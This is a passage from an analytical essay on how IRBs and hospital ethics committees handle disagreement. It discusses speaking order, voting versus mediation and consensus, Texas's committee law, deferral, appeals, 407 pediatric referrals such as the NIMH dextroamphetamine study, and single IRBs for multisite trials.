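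Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first. *Can the Seating Arrangements of FDA's Advisory Panels Influence Voting Outcomes?* (Gaffney, 2013) reports a study by David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee of split votes on one heart-device panel. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. One interpretation is that early speakers win over the undecided, leaving few people for the last speakers to convince. The result also complicates the theory that members copy earlier votes, since when members voted in turn, the last voters could see which side was winning and were still more likely to vote against it.

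### When one member changes the outcome

A unanimous vote can also begin with one member's objection. Enzle, in *Ethics review of multi-centre clinical trials in Canada*, says it is common for a single member to identify a significant ethical issue and persuade all the others that a protocol needs substantial changes or should not go ahead. Enzle offers this as an observation and doesn't count cases.

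Stark's account helps explain how this could happen. A nurse who has watched patients struggle with a device has professional experience that the rest of the board may lack, and that experience can outweigh a dozen general impressions. Meeting procedure also helps, because an objector can ask for a change to the study instead of trying to defeat it. The other members give up very little by agreeing to change a paragraph of the consent form, so a lone objector will probably find it easier to win such a change than to persuade them to reject the protocol.

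Members whose objections prevail can still face hostility from colleagues. *IRBs may be less effective if policies fail to address psychological dynamics* (2004) describes a board reviewing a professor's plan to use students as research subjects. One member warned that recruiting from the professor's own classes would create a conflict of interest. Another member, who knew the professor, attacked the objector's motives, then repeated the remark. The chair did nothing, and the discussion stalled. The objector raised the issue again at a later meeting, and the board eventually made the professor change the recruitment plan.

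The objection succeeded because this member was willing to bring it up twice. Gerald Mozdzierz, the psychologist who observed the exchange, thought the others would probably speak less freely afterwards. Some of their objections may never have reached a meeting.

### Ways to get disagreement into the open

One remedy is to collect members' views in writing before anyone speaks. English committees have an online form with ten headings, on which every member can comment before the meeting. The chair or lead reviewer often works through the headings during the discussion, which should also help prevent criteria from being missed. Members told Sidaway and colleagues that the form helped them prepare and structured the conversation, but some noted that not everyone uses it. The researchers did not compare decisions made with and without the form. Members can read one another's comments, so an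 early comment may sway people in the same way as an early speaker. Hiding the comments until everyone had submitted theirs would bring the form closer to the private estimates in the temperature experiment.

For missed criteria alone, Lidz proposes a simpler method in which the chair would keep a checklist and not move on until the board had dealt with each item.

Chairs can also change the speaking order. Francis DiMario, who chairs the IRB at a children's hospital in Connecticut, says in *IRB Chairs Can Run Better Meetings by Following These Tips* that he tries to speak last and asks quiet members what they think. Cooper and McNair advise chairs to consider whom they call on first and to ask outspoken members privately for help in making others comfortable. They also advise chairs to address everyone the same way, since calling some members "Doctor" and others by their first names signals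 a difference in rank.

Having assigned reviewers speak last is harder, because the other members need someone to explain the study. A board could have the reviewer describe the protocol and its problems first but recommend a decision only after everyone else has spoken. The drug-panel results make this worth trying, but there seems to be no controlled test of this or any other speaking order on an ethics committee.

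Some boards tell members that they may disagree. The IRB office at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences asks members not to vote with the majority "just to go along with the crowd". It may ask dissenters to explain themselves, but assures them that this is only to keep the minutes accurate. *IRB members can agree to disagree. Really.*, a 2014 post by the same office, says that a member can call for a vote once further discussion wouldn't change anyone's mind. Such reassurance is easy to give, but it may not be enough for a member who fears Dr. X.

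Commentators also disagree about whether boards should aim for consensus at all. Cooper and McNair want boards to drop the idea that consensus is good or necessary. Rosenfeld thinks a board should ideally seek consensus before deciding, even if the vote is then split, and suggests surveying members about whether they feel heard. *Deliberation and decisions in the IRB process* rejects voting as a way to resolve conflicts among members and calls for mediation.

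Simultaneous voting has the strongest evidence, although all of it comes from the drug panels. An IRB could adopt it easily. Because the minutes don't have to name the voters, members could mark slips of paper and explain any dissent after the chair had read out the totals. This would stop members from watching one another's hands, but if the chair and one reviewer have done most of the talking, everyone may already know how the vote will go.

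## Hospital ethics committees and the case against voting on moral questions

Some bioethicists think that committees shouldn't vote on moral questions at all, even with paper ballots, which might make a vote more honest. They have made this argument mainly about hospital ethics committees, which are free to stop voting, whereas an IRB has to vote because the Common Rule requires a majority for approval. In *Multi-Institutional Healthcare Ethics Committees* (2009), a critique of hospital committees, the law professor Thaddeus Pope complains that their procedures are almost unregulated.

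### From request to recommendation

Suppose a man is unconscious and on a ventilator. His doctor thinks more treatment will only prolong his dying, but his daughter wants it to continue. Either of them, or a nurse who is uneasy about the case, can ask the hospital's ethics consultation service for help. The whole ethics committee, a few of its members or a single consultant may respond.

*Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed picture of what happens next. Between March 2017 and September 2018, the researchers surveyed the person most involved in ethics at each of 600 randomly sampled general hospitals. About 77% of the hospitals answered at least some of the questions. Sixteen of the questions came from a survey that Ellen Fox led in 1999 and 2000 and published in 2007. Respondents described their own services, mostly from memory,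 so the results may be flattering.

At every hospital with an active service, anyone involved in a case could request a consultation. In 55% of these hospitals the consultants had to notify the patient's attending physician before they began. Only 25% required them to notify the patient or the person who makes decisions for the patient.

The consultants then gather information. More than 90% of services often or always read the patient's chart and spoke individually with staff, 70% regularly spoke with the patient or family, and 63% regularly went to see the patient. Two-thirds regularly held group meetings that included clinical staff, but only 46% regularly held ones that included the family. The daughter might therefore tell a consultant what she wants without hearing the doctor's reasons or being able to answer them.

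Finally, the consultants give their advice and write it up. *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation* reports general agreement that they should always document a consultation in the patient's medical record. Fox and colleagues found that they did not in about 19% of cases.

A typical consultation involves four people. Physicians and nurses each make up a little under a quarter of consultants, and social workers, chaplains and administrators make up around 10% each. Lay people make up 4% and professional ethicists 2%. Only 8% of consultants have completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and 41% taught themselves without formal supervision.

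Most of them also get little practice. The median service handled three cases in the previous year, and 14% of services handled none. Large hospitals account for a disproportionate share of the estimated 68,000 cases a year nationally.

### How services reach a recommendation

The two surveys asked what consultations produced. These are the average shares of each service's cases:

| Result | 1999–2000 | 2017–2018 |
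|---|---|---|
| One best course of action | 46% | 46% |
| A range of acceptable actions | 41% | 50% |
| No specific recommendation | 13% | 4% |

In about half of cases, the consultants did not have to choose a single answer. If two would withdraw the ventilator and two would continue it, they can agree that both options are acceptable and leave the choice to the family. The survey cannot show how often consultants offer a range of options because they all consider them acceptable, and how often they do so to avoid resolving a disagreement among themselves.

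The first survey found that some services put their recommendations to a committee vote. Fox's team repeated 16 questions, none of them about voting, so comparing the surveys doesn't show whether the practice has become more or less common.

Ethics committees probably vote in only a minority of cases. A lone consultant has nobody to vote with, and a team of four can often reach agreement by talking. Voting is most likely when the full committee hears a case, which happens in about 22% of consultations at the average hospital. But these cases may include many of the deepest moral disagreements if other hospitals work as Sibley Memorial Hospital in Washington did. Pope notes that a small on-call group there tried to help the parties agree and called in the full committee if it failed.

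Large hospitals increasingly rely on a single consultant for each case, which avoids disagreement only because the consultant has no colleague on the case. The share of hospitals that generally work this way rose from 9% to 19% between the surveys, and in hospitals with at least 400 beds, individual consultants now handle nearly half of all cases.

### Fiester's argument

Autumn Fiester, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2011 that voting is morally indefensible in what Fiester calls "aporetic" cases, after the Greek word for perplexity. In these cases, people can justify opposing positions with moral reasons, rather than pure self-interest, and neither side can simply dismiss the other's reasons. For example, a dying man's daughter may believe that he valued every day of life, while his doctor may believe that it is wrong to put him through painful treatment that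 cannot help him.

*Deliberation and decisions in the IRB process* reports Fiester's argument that moral disagreement, unlike disagreement about facts people can verify, is a sign of moral uncertainty. A committee can look up whether an investigator met a deadline, but it has no comparable way to find out whether a longer life matters more than relief from suffering.

If nobody has the moral knowledge to rank these values, neither does the committee. When its members vote 5–4 to withdraw the ventilator, they rank the values anyway, and the preference of five people becomes the committee's answer. Fiester concludes that the committee should mediate instead, because mediation "does not claim moral authority when there is none to be had".

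A mediator helps the people in a dispute find an outcome they can all accept, without ruling on who is right. In the ventilator case, the mediator might discover that the daughter thinks the doctors gave up on her father because he is old, and that the doctor would accept another week of treatment if it had a definite end. They could agree to continue for a week and then stop if he has not improved, even if they still disagree about how much a few more days of life are worth. Fiester also values mediation because it includes everyone the outcome affects, and can keep the most powerful people from imposing their values.

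This reasoning applies to recommendations as well as votes, because a consultant who recommends withdrawing the ventilator also puts one value ahead of another, as does a committee that recommends it unanimously. Fiester accepts this implication. *The Failure of the Consult Model* (2007), Fiester's response to the first Fox survey, had already suggested replacing ethics consultation with mediation. By this standard, hospitals have made little progress, since they recommend a single course of action as often as they did in 2000.

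Fiester argues in *Neglected Ends* that when people disagree profoundly, a consultation that aims mainly at a recommendation and ends when the consultants give one can leave families and staff with lasting distress. Few hospitals ask families and staff whether this happens. In the follow-up by Fox and colleagues, only 19% of hospitals had a formal process for evaluating their service, and 8% of those mentioned surveying the people involved in consultations.

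Fiester infers uncertainty from disagreement too quickly. Members may disagree because one of them is wrong. Suppose eight members want to continue treating a disabled patient, and the ninth wants to stop because he thinks disabled people's lives are worth less. The members disagree, but their positions aren't both justified. Fiester's definition of an aporetic case would exclude this one, but somebody has to apply that definition, and the members may also disagree about whether a case meets it.

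A committee can vote on a moral question without claiming to know the right answer. People who lose an election don't usually conclude that they were wrong about taxes. They accept the result because someone has to govern and every vote counted equally. A committee could similarly say that it had split 5–4, that both sides had good reasons, and that it was following the majority because it had to give an answer.

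Fiester might reply that voters in an election choose for themselves, while the nine committee members choose for a patient who isn't one of them. This is a serious problem, but it has little to do with voting, because it would remain if all nine agreed.

Another argument for mediation doesn't depend on the points above. *Conflict Resolution in the Clinical Setting* (2015) observes that ethics consultations are often more about conflict than moral puzzlement, which is why the field now treats conflict resolution as a core skill for consultants. If the daughter distrusts the doctor because nobody returned her calls for three days, an apology and a long conversation may help more than any analysis of the value of life.

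But mediators who stay neutral between the parties may fail the patient. The AMA's *Ethics consultations* (2022) tells physicians who act as consultants to balance everyone's concerns while focusing on protecting the patient's needs and values. Suppose the father had written that he never wanted more than a few days on a ventilator, and the daughter and doctor agree on a month. A consultant who is supposed to protect the patient should object to that consensus.

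### A growth hormone trial and a scarring study

In *Deliberation and decisions in the IRB process*, Nancy Dubler extends Fiester's reasoning to research boards. Dubler, a lawyer who regularly argued against taking votes in the IRB at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, gives two examples, one real and one invented.

In the real case, the board reviewed a trial of synthetic growth hormone for children. Doctors wanted to replace hormone taken from human bodies, which could spread Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The synthetic version had the same molecular structure and was already available, but it was extremely expensive and insurers often wouldn't pay for it. Every child in the trial would get weekly injections for two years, but for one of those years the injections would contain no hormone.

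Supporters argued that insurers would not cover the drug until the FDA approved it, so the trial would eventually help many more children. They also argued that poor children who took part would get a treatment their parents could not afford, and that a year of it was worth a year of placebo injections. Opponents replied that no parent who could afford the drug would accept the placebo year, so the study would exploit children because they were poor. The board voted to approve the trial over what Dubler calls "vociferous objection". In Dubler's view, the vote decided the matter without reconciling the moral claims or the people who made them.

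As with the toddlers' blood draws, the members could agree on every fact about the hormone and still disagree about whether the trial was fair.

Dubler invented the other case for a law school class. In it, researchers plan to test treatments for scarring in African American patients by creating scars on volunteers' skin, some of which might be permanent. Students who favored the study said it addressed a neglected problem with few effective treatments. Those against it cited the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, and experiments that tested the skin drug Retin-A on prisoners. The class used a consensus process instead of voting. This clarified the issues, and the class adjourned until members of the affected community could take part.

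Bringing in the community was a good idea, since the students were arguing about a risk that other people would bear. Potential volunteers might care much more about existing scars than the students assumed, or might find the proposal insulting. But the example doesn't show that consensus works better than voting. The class had no researcher waiting for an answer, and it never had to decide whether to approve the study. The invited guests might have disagreed with one another too.

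A board that votes could have done the same thing. Any member can move to defer a study, and the Common Rule lets boards invite outside experts. The growth hormone board could have asked parents of children who needed the drug what they thought of the placebo year. Its failure to reconcile the two sides may have had more to do with when it voted than with voting itself.

Dubler would reply that voting encourages boards to stop too early. Under Robert's Rules of Order, the standard American manual for running meetings, members who are uncomfortable or "just plain bored" can push for a vote. A consensus process requires them to give reasons and look for changes that would make a study less objectionable. For the hormone trial, members could have discussed a shorter placebo period or a guaranteed supply of the drug afterwards. Boards that vote can discuss such changes too, but the majority has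 little reason to do so.

Dubler overstates how free IRBs are to follow this advice. A board can mediate for as long as it likes, but the Common Rule still requires it to vote at the end. Dubler describes the regulations as silent on how to resolve disputes over a protocol, and treats majority voting as something boards adopted to fill the gap.

### What makes a consensus worth following

If a majority has no special moral authority, it isn't obvious why a consensus would have any. Pope cites *Deciding Together*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno's 1995 book on moral consensus in bioethics, as a source on the hospital committees that once decided whether particular patients should have abortions or be sterilized. Such a committee could agree unanimously to sterilize a woman against her will, and the agreement would do nothing to justify the operation. Pope also quotes a later book in which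 Moreno warns that a committee system "can easily lead to abuse".

Walker and Lovat (2022) argue in *The Moral Authority of Consensus* that agreement has moral authority only if it comes from a conversation that includes the people the decision affects. Participants must be willing to understand one another, free to question any argument, and under no open or hidden pressure. Someone must explain the technical terms. Everyone should have an equal opportunity to speak, although an experienced neurosurgeon's opinion about the outcome of a head injury deserves extra weight.

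Following the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Walker and Lovat hold that in a society whose members have different values, discussion under these conditions makes an answer right for the case at hand, rather than just helping people find it. They don't claim that the answer would be right elsewhere.

Walker and Lovat also distinguish consensus, which may be reluctant, from acquiescence and compromise. They call it acquiescence when participants give in out of kindness or under pressure, and compromise when participants trade favors or agree just to get the matter finished. Other philosophers use "compromise" for roughly what Walker and Lovat call consensus.

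These distinctions are useful but hard for an observer to apply. A daughter who agrees to stop treatment because the doctor's reasons persuaded her may say the same words as one who agrees because she is exhausted. IRBs have a similar problem with members who vote for a study and tell the chair about their doubts afterwards.

Many hospital consultations would not meet even the basic conditions. A family that never attends a meeting with the doctors cannot question their arguments, and fewer than half of consultation services regularly hold such meetings. If four employees discuss the case among themselves and agree, they have a consensus in the ordinary sense, but by Walker and Lovat's standard their agreement has no more authority than a 3–1 vote.

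In *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees*, Carreira (2026) argues that committees should vote only in exceptional circumstances, because a vote counts members' positions without showing how well they can justify them. Carreira wants committees to explain in writing how they weighed the conflicting principles in a case.

Carreira writes that "the evidence demonstrates" that committees should restrict voting, but the article is a narrative review with no new data. It draws mainly on research from North America and western Europe, and Carreira acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposed standards for a good opinion. The case against voting therefore still rests on philosophical argument rather than on any comparison between committees that vote and committees that don't.

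Carreira's proposal may change very little in practice. The Canadian policy and version 7.7 of the British procedures already had committees try for consensus before voting on a disputed study. If a disagreement that remains after long discussion counts as an exceptional circumstance, these committees already follow the rule. Requiring them to give reasons would be a bigger change, and they could give reasons whether or not they voted.

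### When the parties do not agree

Mediation can fail. One of Pope's opening examples is a patient in a coma whose son wants to stop aggressive treatment and whose daughter demands that the hospital do everything. A mediator may get them to accept a trial week of treatment. But if the daughter's religion forbids ending life support and the son thinks his father would have hated living this way, another week may bring them no closer to agreement.

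The ventilator keeps running while they talk, so if they never agree, the daughter gets what she wanted without persuading anyone. A process that takes no side between two values can therefore still favor the one the current treatment serves. Pope notes that something similar happens in court, where judges typically order hospitals to continue treatment until a full hearing, and the patient often dies before then.

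Research boards have the opposite default, because a study cannot start until the board approves it. If the Montefiore board had required unanimity, opponents of the hormone trial could have blocked it by withholding their agreement. A unanimity rule gives each member a veto, but a veto can only preserve the default, so supporters of the trial could not have used one to start it.

The veto might sometimes be good, because a strong default against risky research protects people who have no seat on the board, and a single member may be the only one to notice that a study exploits them. But a mistaken or stubborn member can use the veto too. In the hormone case, it would also have been bad for children whose families couldn't get the drug until insurers agreed to pay for it.

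Sometimes a mediator has nobody to mediate between. Another of Pope's patients is in a coma, and the hospital cannot find any family or friends. When Pope was writing, several states gave ethics committees a formal role in deciding treatment for such patients. The members can discuss the case for as long as the patient's condition allows, but if they still disagree, they need some way to decide.

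Voting also has the advantage of recording disagreement. If a committee reports that seven members favored withdrawal and two opposed it, and gives both sides' reasons, the family learns that some members shared its view and which arguments to raise with another doctor. A report that the committee "reached consensus" could mean that all nine members found the case easy or that two gave up their objections. Dubler is right that voting lets a majority ignore a minority, but a badly run search for consensus can also leave the minority's view out of the record.

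The objections to voting apply mostly to voting early and without giving reasons. A committee could try mediation first, set a deadline, and vote only if the parties still disagree. It would then publish the count along with the arguments on each side. Fiester would still object that the majority has no authority to choose between the values, but somebody has to choose, and leaving the ventilator on is also a choice.

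### When a committee's finding has legal force

Ethics committees originally had a much narrower legal role than they do now. In the Quinlan case, the New Jersey court required the committee to confirm that the patient had no reasonable possibility of emerging from her coma. *Legal Briefing* (Pope, 2011) describes this as more of a "prognosis committee" made up of physicians. Doctors who vote on a prognosis may be wrong, but the question is within their expertise.

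Most committees now advise on moral questions too, and the influence of their advice varies a great deal in practice. Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* reports on interviews with 31 clinical ethicists in 2021. Some said clinicians, administrators and lawyers deferred to them, while others had trouble getting anyone to follow their recommendations. Pope quotes several writers who think committees' advice usually prevails, including one who calls its practical effect "akin to power".

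Texas gives a committee's finding legal consequences. Once the committee has sided with the medical team and the time for arranging a transfer has run out, the hospital no longer has to continue life-sustaining treatment, even if the family objects. The committee's decision depends partly on the prognosis and partly on what the treatment is supposed to achieve, so the members are also ruling on values.

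This changes what mediation can do. Where the committee can only advise, a daughter who refuses to stop treatment has a strong position, and the doctors have good reason to keep talking to her. In Texas, the doctors know they can go to the committee if she won't agree. She may settle for a short extension because she expects the committee to side with them. That would probably count as acquiescence by Walker and Lovat's standard.

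The committee's membership also matters more when it decides disputes. Most members, and often all, work for the hospital involved. Pope quotes a 2007 article on the Texas law in which the physician Robert Truog called them "unavoidably 'insiders'". They may want to support their colleagues, and the hospital may be paying for the care in question. This does less harm in mediation, because a family that distrusts the committee can refuse what it proposes. IRBs recuse members with a conflicting interest, but a hospital committee that recused every employee would often have almost nobody left.

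Texans have complained to their legislature about how these committees decide. Pope cites testimony from 2006 in which Richard Mullin objected that committees had no system of review, clear standards or required qualifications for members. He also pointed out that they didn't report whether a decision was unanimous or passed by a slim majority, or whether anyone dissented. In 2007, Colleen Horton of the University of Texas criticized the lack of oversight and consistency. Texas has amended the law since then, so these complaints describe an earlier version of the procedure.

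Fiester worries that a vote makes the majority's view seem more authoritative than it is, and Mullin's objection is the reverse. A family in Texas may already be facing a decision with the force of law, and a 5–4 split would be one of the most useful things it could learn. The split would suggest that another hospital's committee might well decide differently, and the family could show it to a doctor there.

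The legal scholar Susan Wolf argued in the early 1990s that committees facing very hard cases should act as adjudicators and protect patients' interests, but she found little evidence that most had fair procedures for doing so. Fletcher, in *The Bioethics Movement and Hospital Ethics Committees*, describes this as a kind of identity crisis over whether committees should advise or judge. An advisory committee can be informal because people are free to ignore it, but if a committee can end a patient's treatment, the family needs notice of the meeting, a chance to respond and written reasons, much as an IRB must give reasons to an investigator whose study it rejects.

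Pope would move the power to decide from the hospital's own committee to one with members from several institutions. Such a committee would have less reason to protect the hospital. It would still need a voting rule, because people from different hospitals can disagree about the value of another month on a ventilator as easily as colleagues can.

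## Postponing a decision or passing it to another body

An IRB that cannot agree on a study rarely has to decide the same day. It can ask the investigator for more information or changes and review the study again next month, or it can seek outside help. Both options avoid a vote that some members would lose, which makes them attractive even when they don't resolve the disagreement.

### When a board has to look again

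An IRB can approve a study with conditions only if the study would satisfy every approval criterion once those conditions were met. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees IRBs, gives examples in *Approval of Research with Conditions* (2010). They show that whether a board can approve with conditions or has to defer often depends on how it words its request.

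A board can sometimes avoid deferring a study by requiring a specific change instead of asking a question. If it asks whether the study will exclude people who recently took aspirin, it has to defer. If it tells the investigator to exclude them, it can approve the study at once, and a staff member can check later that the exclusion was added. Similarly, instead of asking when surgical patients will give their consent and waiting for a reply, the board can require the investigator to seek consent at a clinic visit at least a week before the operation.

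A board can avoid many postponements by settling the open question itself. It can require even substantial changes without postponing, as long as it states clearly what they must achieve. Whoever checks the changes needs suitable expertise but doesn't have to be a board member. For example, an administrator can confirm that a $500 payment has been moved out of the "Benefits" section of a consent form, while a question about doses may need a specialist.

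A board must defer a study when it needs material from the researchers that it can't write itself and can't be sure it will find convincing. OHRP's examples are a justification for using a placebo when a treatment exists, a justification for enrolling children, and a new hypothesis with a new design to match. The University of Rochester also defers studies whose documents contradict one another so much that the board is unsure what the research involves.

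Conditions can partly resolve a dispute about values. Suppose half the board would accept the toddlers' blood draws if the study paid parents less, and the other half would reject them whatever the payment. Lowering the payment persuades only the first group. The study may then pass, since approval takes only a majority, but the members still disagree about whether it is fair.

### What happened to thirteen deferred studies

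Chlebowski's 1984 study of one hospital's IRB found that the board deferred 13 of its 168 new protocols, or 7.7%, and disapproved none, according to the National Academies. Investigators resubmitted nine of the 13, and the board approved all nine, while the other four did not proceed.

The board had three main reasons for deferring. Some designs seemed unlikely to answer the research question, which made risks and benefits hard to compare. Some consent forms had major problems. Lay members also worried that some studies did not protect participants well enough. Investigators can address the first two problems by redesigning the study or rewriting the form. A worry about protection might concern a missing safeguard, or it might reflect a belief that nobody should run the study at all, and Chlebowski's counts do not separate the two.

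They also can't show why the nine resubmitted studies passed. The revisions may have met the objections, or the objectors may have felt they had made their point and stopped arguing. Few members were still voting no by the end, since 97% of the board's decisions were unanimous. That leaves about nine split decisions if the figure covers all 306 new and continuing reviews.

The four abandoned studies are harder to interpret. Their investigators may have lost funding, changed jobs, or found the requested changes impossible. They may also have concluded that the board would never agree, in which case the board had in effect refused the studies without a vote. This matters to investigators because a formal disapproval would have given them written reasons and a right to respond. Deferral is also easier for board members, who don't have to vote against a colleague's project. A board could find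 out how often investigators give up for this reason by asking everyone who abandons a deferred study.

### Advice from outside and referral to the full board

A board can consult outside experts and still make the decision itself. These experts have no vote in the US or Canada, and under TCPS 2 the board is free to disregard their advice. If a board keeps needing the same kind of advice, the institution should, under the policy, change the membership to give someone with that knowledge a vote.

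An outside expert, like a cardiologist on the board, helps more with facts than with values. An economist could tell the board how far a payment would go in a poor household, but the members would still have to decide whether offering it was fair. The argument has usually started by the time a board looks for an adviser, so each side may prefer someone it expects to agree with it.

A case can also move from a single reviewer to the full board. The single reviewer who handles some minimal-risk studies can use all the board's powers except disapproval, so a reviewer who can't approve a study must ask for changes or send it to a full meeting. In Canada, a lone reviewer who wants to refuse a study must likewise take it to the full board, which has to endorse the refusal before the researcher hears about it.

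In both countries, a single reviewer can approve these studies, but rejecting one requires a board meeting. This protects researchers from one member's private objection. It protects participants less, because a reviewer who is too easily satisfied can approve a study without hearing a colleague disagree. Canadian reviewers must at least report their decisions to the board afterwards.

### Appeals and the one-way veto

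A Canadian researcher who disagrees with a board's decision can ask it to reconsider, and the board must do so promptly. The researcher can also ask this when the board approves a study with conditions, if the researcher thinks the required changes would ruin the study. The researcher has to explain what went wrong in the review or which parts of the decision the policy does not support.

If the board still refuses, the researcher can appeal. Whoever set up the board appoints an appeal committee with a similar range of expertise, and nobody from the original board may serve on it. The researcher and a representative of the board can each address the committee, but both leave before it deliberates. The committee can approve the study, reject it or ask for changes. Its decision is final within the institution, although a court may be able to review it.

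According to TCPS 2, an appeal is not a forum merely for seeking a second opinion, but when the dispute is about values, an appeal seems to be only that. The new committee has the same facts and similar expertise, and if it gives more weight to the benefits for future patients, that doesn't show that the first board gave them too little. The appeal does end the argument, and the people who decide it have no earlier vote to defend.

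US researchers have had less consistent access to appeals. In the 1970s survey by Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum, half the boards had an appeals procedure, according to the National Academies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, officials such as a dean can stop a study that an IRB has approved but cannot grant an appeal by approving one that it has refused. eCFR's *Review by institution* sets the same rule for trials regulated by the FDA.

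This one-way veto makes sense because universities get money and prestige from research, so most of the pressure on officials is likely to be toward approval. The rule only stops them from approving a study against the board's decision.

Board members who voted against an approved study can still hope that the hospital will decline to host it, but the dean cannot overturn a refusal, so members who supported a refused study have to persuade their colleagues or wait for a better version. Canadian institutions can't override a refusal either, but an appeal committee can. This keeps the power to reverse a board with people who know research ethics rather than with administrators.

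### Studies of children that a local board cannot approve

US rules let a higher authority approve some studies of children that a local board could not. This is called a "407" review, after section 46.407 of the federal regulations.

A local IRB may approve research on children if the risk is minimal, if the risk is greater but the study could directly benefit the children who take part, or if the risk is slightly above minimal and the study, though of no direct benefit to them, is likely to produce vital knowledge about a disorder they have. A study of healthy children that offers them no direct benefit can qualify only as minimal risk. If the board thinks the risk is even slightly higher, it cannot approve the study, however valuable the research might be.

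The board can instead refer the study to HHS if it finds that the study offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children. Under HHS guidance, the board must first make sure that the study meets all the other requirements and that the investigator has made any changes the board asked for. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which is part of HHS, may send the study back and suggest that the board could approve it after all.

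The National Institute of Mental Health made one of these referrals. Its researchers wanted to scan the brains of children aged 9 to 18 after giving them a single 10-milligram dose of dextroamphetamine, a stimulant used to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some of the children had ADHD, and others, including 14 in a control group, did not.

On October 28, 2003, the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) IRB voted 6–4 that a study posed more than minimal risk to healthy children. A motion to wait for the next meeting then tied 5–5, with one abstention (NIMH, 2003). The chair, Donald Rosenstein, broke the tie in favor of waiting. The federal majority rule applies to approving a study, so it did not prevent the postponement.

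Rosenstein sent members a national advisory committee's report on the rules about children, and they met again a week later. According to NIMH's *Final Minutes* (2003), one member argued that a dose was within the risks of daily life because so many children already take stimulants, some of them probably by mistake. Others pointed out that very little was known about what a single dose does to a healthy child. It might conceivably make later drug abuse more likely. One member thought nothing could justify giving a child a controlled substance without a medical reason.

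After a week of reading, a motion to classify the study as minimal risk failed 5–7, almost the same split as the earlier 4–6. Individual members may have changed their minds, but the extra time did not bring the two sides together.

Although its members could not agree about the risk, the board then voted 10 to 0, with 2 abstentions, to refer the study to a national panel for a decision. The referral probably suited both sides because the study could still be approved, and no healthy children would be exposed to the drug in the meantime.

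The investigators first had to revise the protocol. In January, the board made further requests, including a safety monitoring plan and pregnancy tests for girls who had begun menstruating (NIMH, 2004). In March, the chair's referral memo set out both positions (NIMH, 2004). Supporters had compared the dose to playing contact sports or drinking a lot of caffeine. Opponents feared that a child might conclude that experimenting with stimulants, or even cocaine, was safe. The memo reported a divided vote and enclosed the minutes, so the next reviewers could see what the members had argued about. NIH sent the formal request to OHRP in April.

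Because FDA rules also applied, the case went to the agency's pediatric committees. On September 10, 2004, its Pediatric Ethics Subcommittee concluded that the risk was slightly more than minimal and that the study could proceed under certain conditions, as reported in The Pink Sheet Daily's *Attention Deficit Study In Healthy Children Can Proceed Under Certain Conditions*. The parent committee accepted this conclusion five days later. It added that researchers should not give participants stimulants before enrollment, according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *Dextroamphetamine Study Should Avoid Prior Stimulant Use, Pediatric Cmte. Says*. Both committees could only make recommendations, and the FDA commissioner and the Secretary of HHS were to make the final decision.

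The subcommittee agreed with the local majority about the risk but still supported the study. The local board could not have done so, because it could not approve a study that exposed healthy children to more than minimal risk. Escalation helped here because the higher body had an option the board lacked. Another local board, limited to the same three categories, might well have split over the same question.

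The recommendation meant that one member's objection to giving healthy children a controlled substance at all would not decide the case, but it did not show that the objection was wrong.

When only HHS rules apply, OHRP convenes the panel itself. The experts meet in public and then each write a separate recommendation, whereas the FDA subcommittee sends its parent committee a consensus report. Separate recommendations would let the Secretary see a 6–4 split that a consensus report might hide. The public can read and comment on the protocol and excerpts from the board's minutes. If the institution refuses to release these documents, the review may have to stop.

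These reviews are rare. *Special committee looks at subject protections* quotes an estimate of no more than seven expert panels between 1983 and late 2000, followed by perhaps half a dozen in the next few years. The FDA lists only five referrals that reached a public meeting between 2004 and 2017. *Committee looking at 407 review process* quotes a concern that, without clear criteria, the procedure could become a "wastepaper basket" for studies that IRBs did not want to handle. The small numbers suggest that this hasn't happened, but they could also mean that boards avoid the procedure. A board has a reason to call a good study's risk minimal if doing so spares the study many months of delay.

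Privately funded studies may fall outside this system. For those, HHS recommends that institutions consider convening their own panels of independent experts and inviting comments from the local community. *Local 407 Panel Review of Pediatric Research* describes the University of Nebraska Medical Center's procedure for doing this. A local panel will need outside members to be as independent as a national one.

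### One board for many hospitals

A study at many hospitals used to need approval from each hospital's board, and the boards could reach conflicting decisions. An NIH policy and the revised Common Rule now require many multisite studies to use a single IRB, whose decision covers every US site.

Hospitals were often reluctant to pass review to an outside board when they had a choice. For *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States*, Flynn, Hahn and colleagues (2013) consulted experts and interviewed 25 people at six institutions that did not routinely use a central board. The obstacles included fear of lawsuits, lost review fees and doubts about the quality of an outside board's work. Many interviewees also wanted to protect their own patients, whom they saw as unique. One said "these are our friends and family". A patient advocate on the research team thought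 few, if any, local differences justified treating patients differently.

Flynn and colleagues also found that many institutions ran other checks, such as those on investigators' conflicts of interest, through their IRB offices, so giving up ethical review seemed to mean giving up those checks too. They proposed separating the two, so that the single IRB reviews the ethics while each hospital keeps its other duties and decides whether to take part. This preserves the one-way veto, because a hospital can stay out of a study that the single IRB approved but cannot use its own approval to go ahead with one that the single IRB refused.

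Using a single IRB prevents conflicting decisions but doesn't settle the disagreement behind them. Suppose a trial involves ten hospitals, and seven of their boards would approve it while three would refuse because they give more weight to the risk. With separate reviews, the trial runs at seven hospitals. With a single review, one board decides for all ten hospitals, so the trial can run at all of them or at none. Picking that board at random would give the trial a 70% chance of approval.

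The people on that one board therefore matter a great deal, and outsiders know little about how they decide. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers asked 49 single IRBs to let them observe meetings and interview members and staff. Only 20 agreed to take part in any way, and ten of those allowed both observation and interviews. Nine of the 11 academic boards took part, compared with seven of the 30 commercial ones. The four largest commercial boards all declined. Several administrators at commercial boards were interested, but their companies' owners saw no business advantage in taking part.

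### What to settle before the meeting ends

If a board is split over a trial that gives some seriously ill patients a placebo, and a member moves to defer it, the chair should ask members on each side what would change their minds before calling a vote on the motion. One opponent may want to know how quickly patients who get worse can switch to the real treatment, which the investigator can answer. If nobody can name anything, deferral is unlikely to help, and the board should vote on the trial or look for a body with more options.

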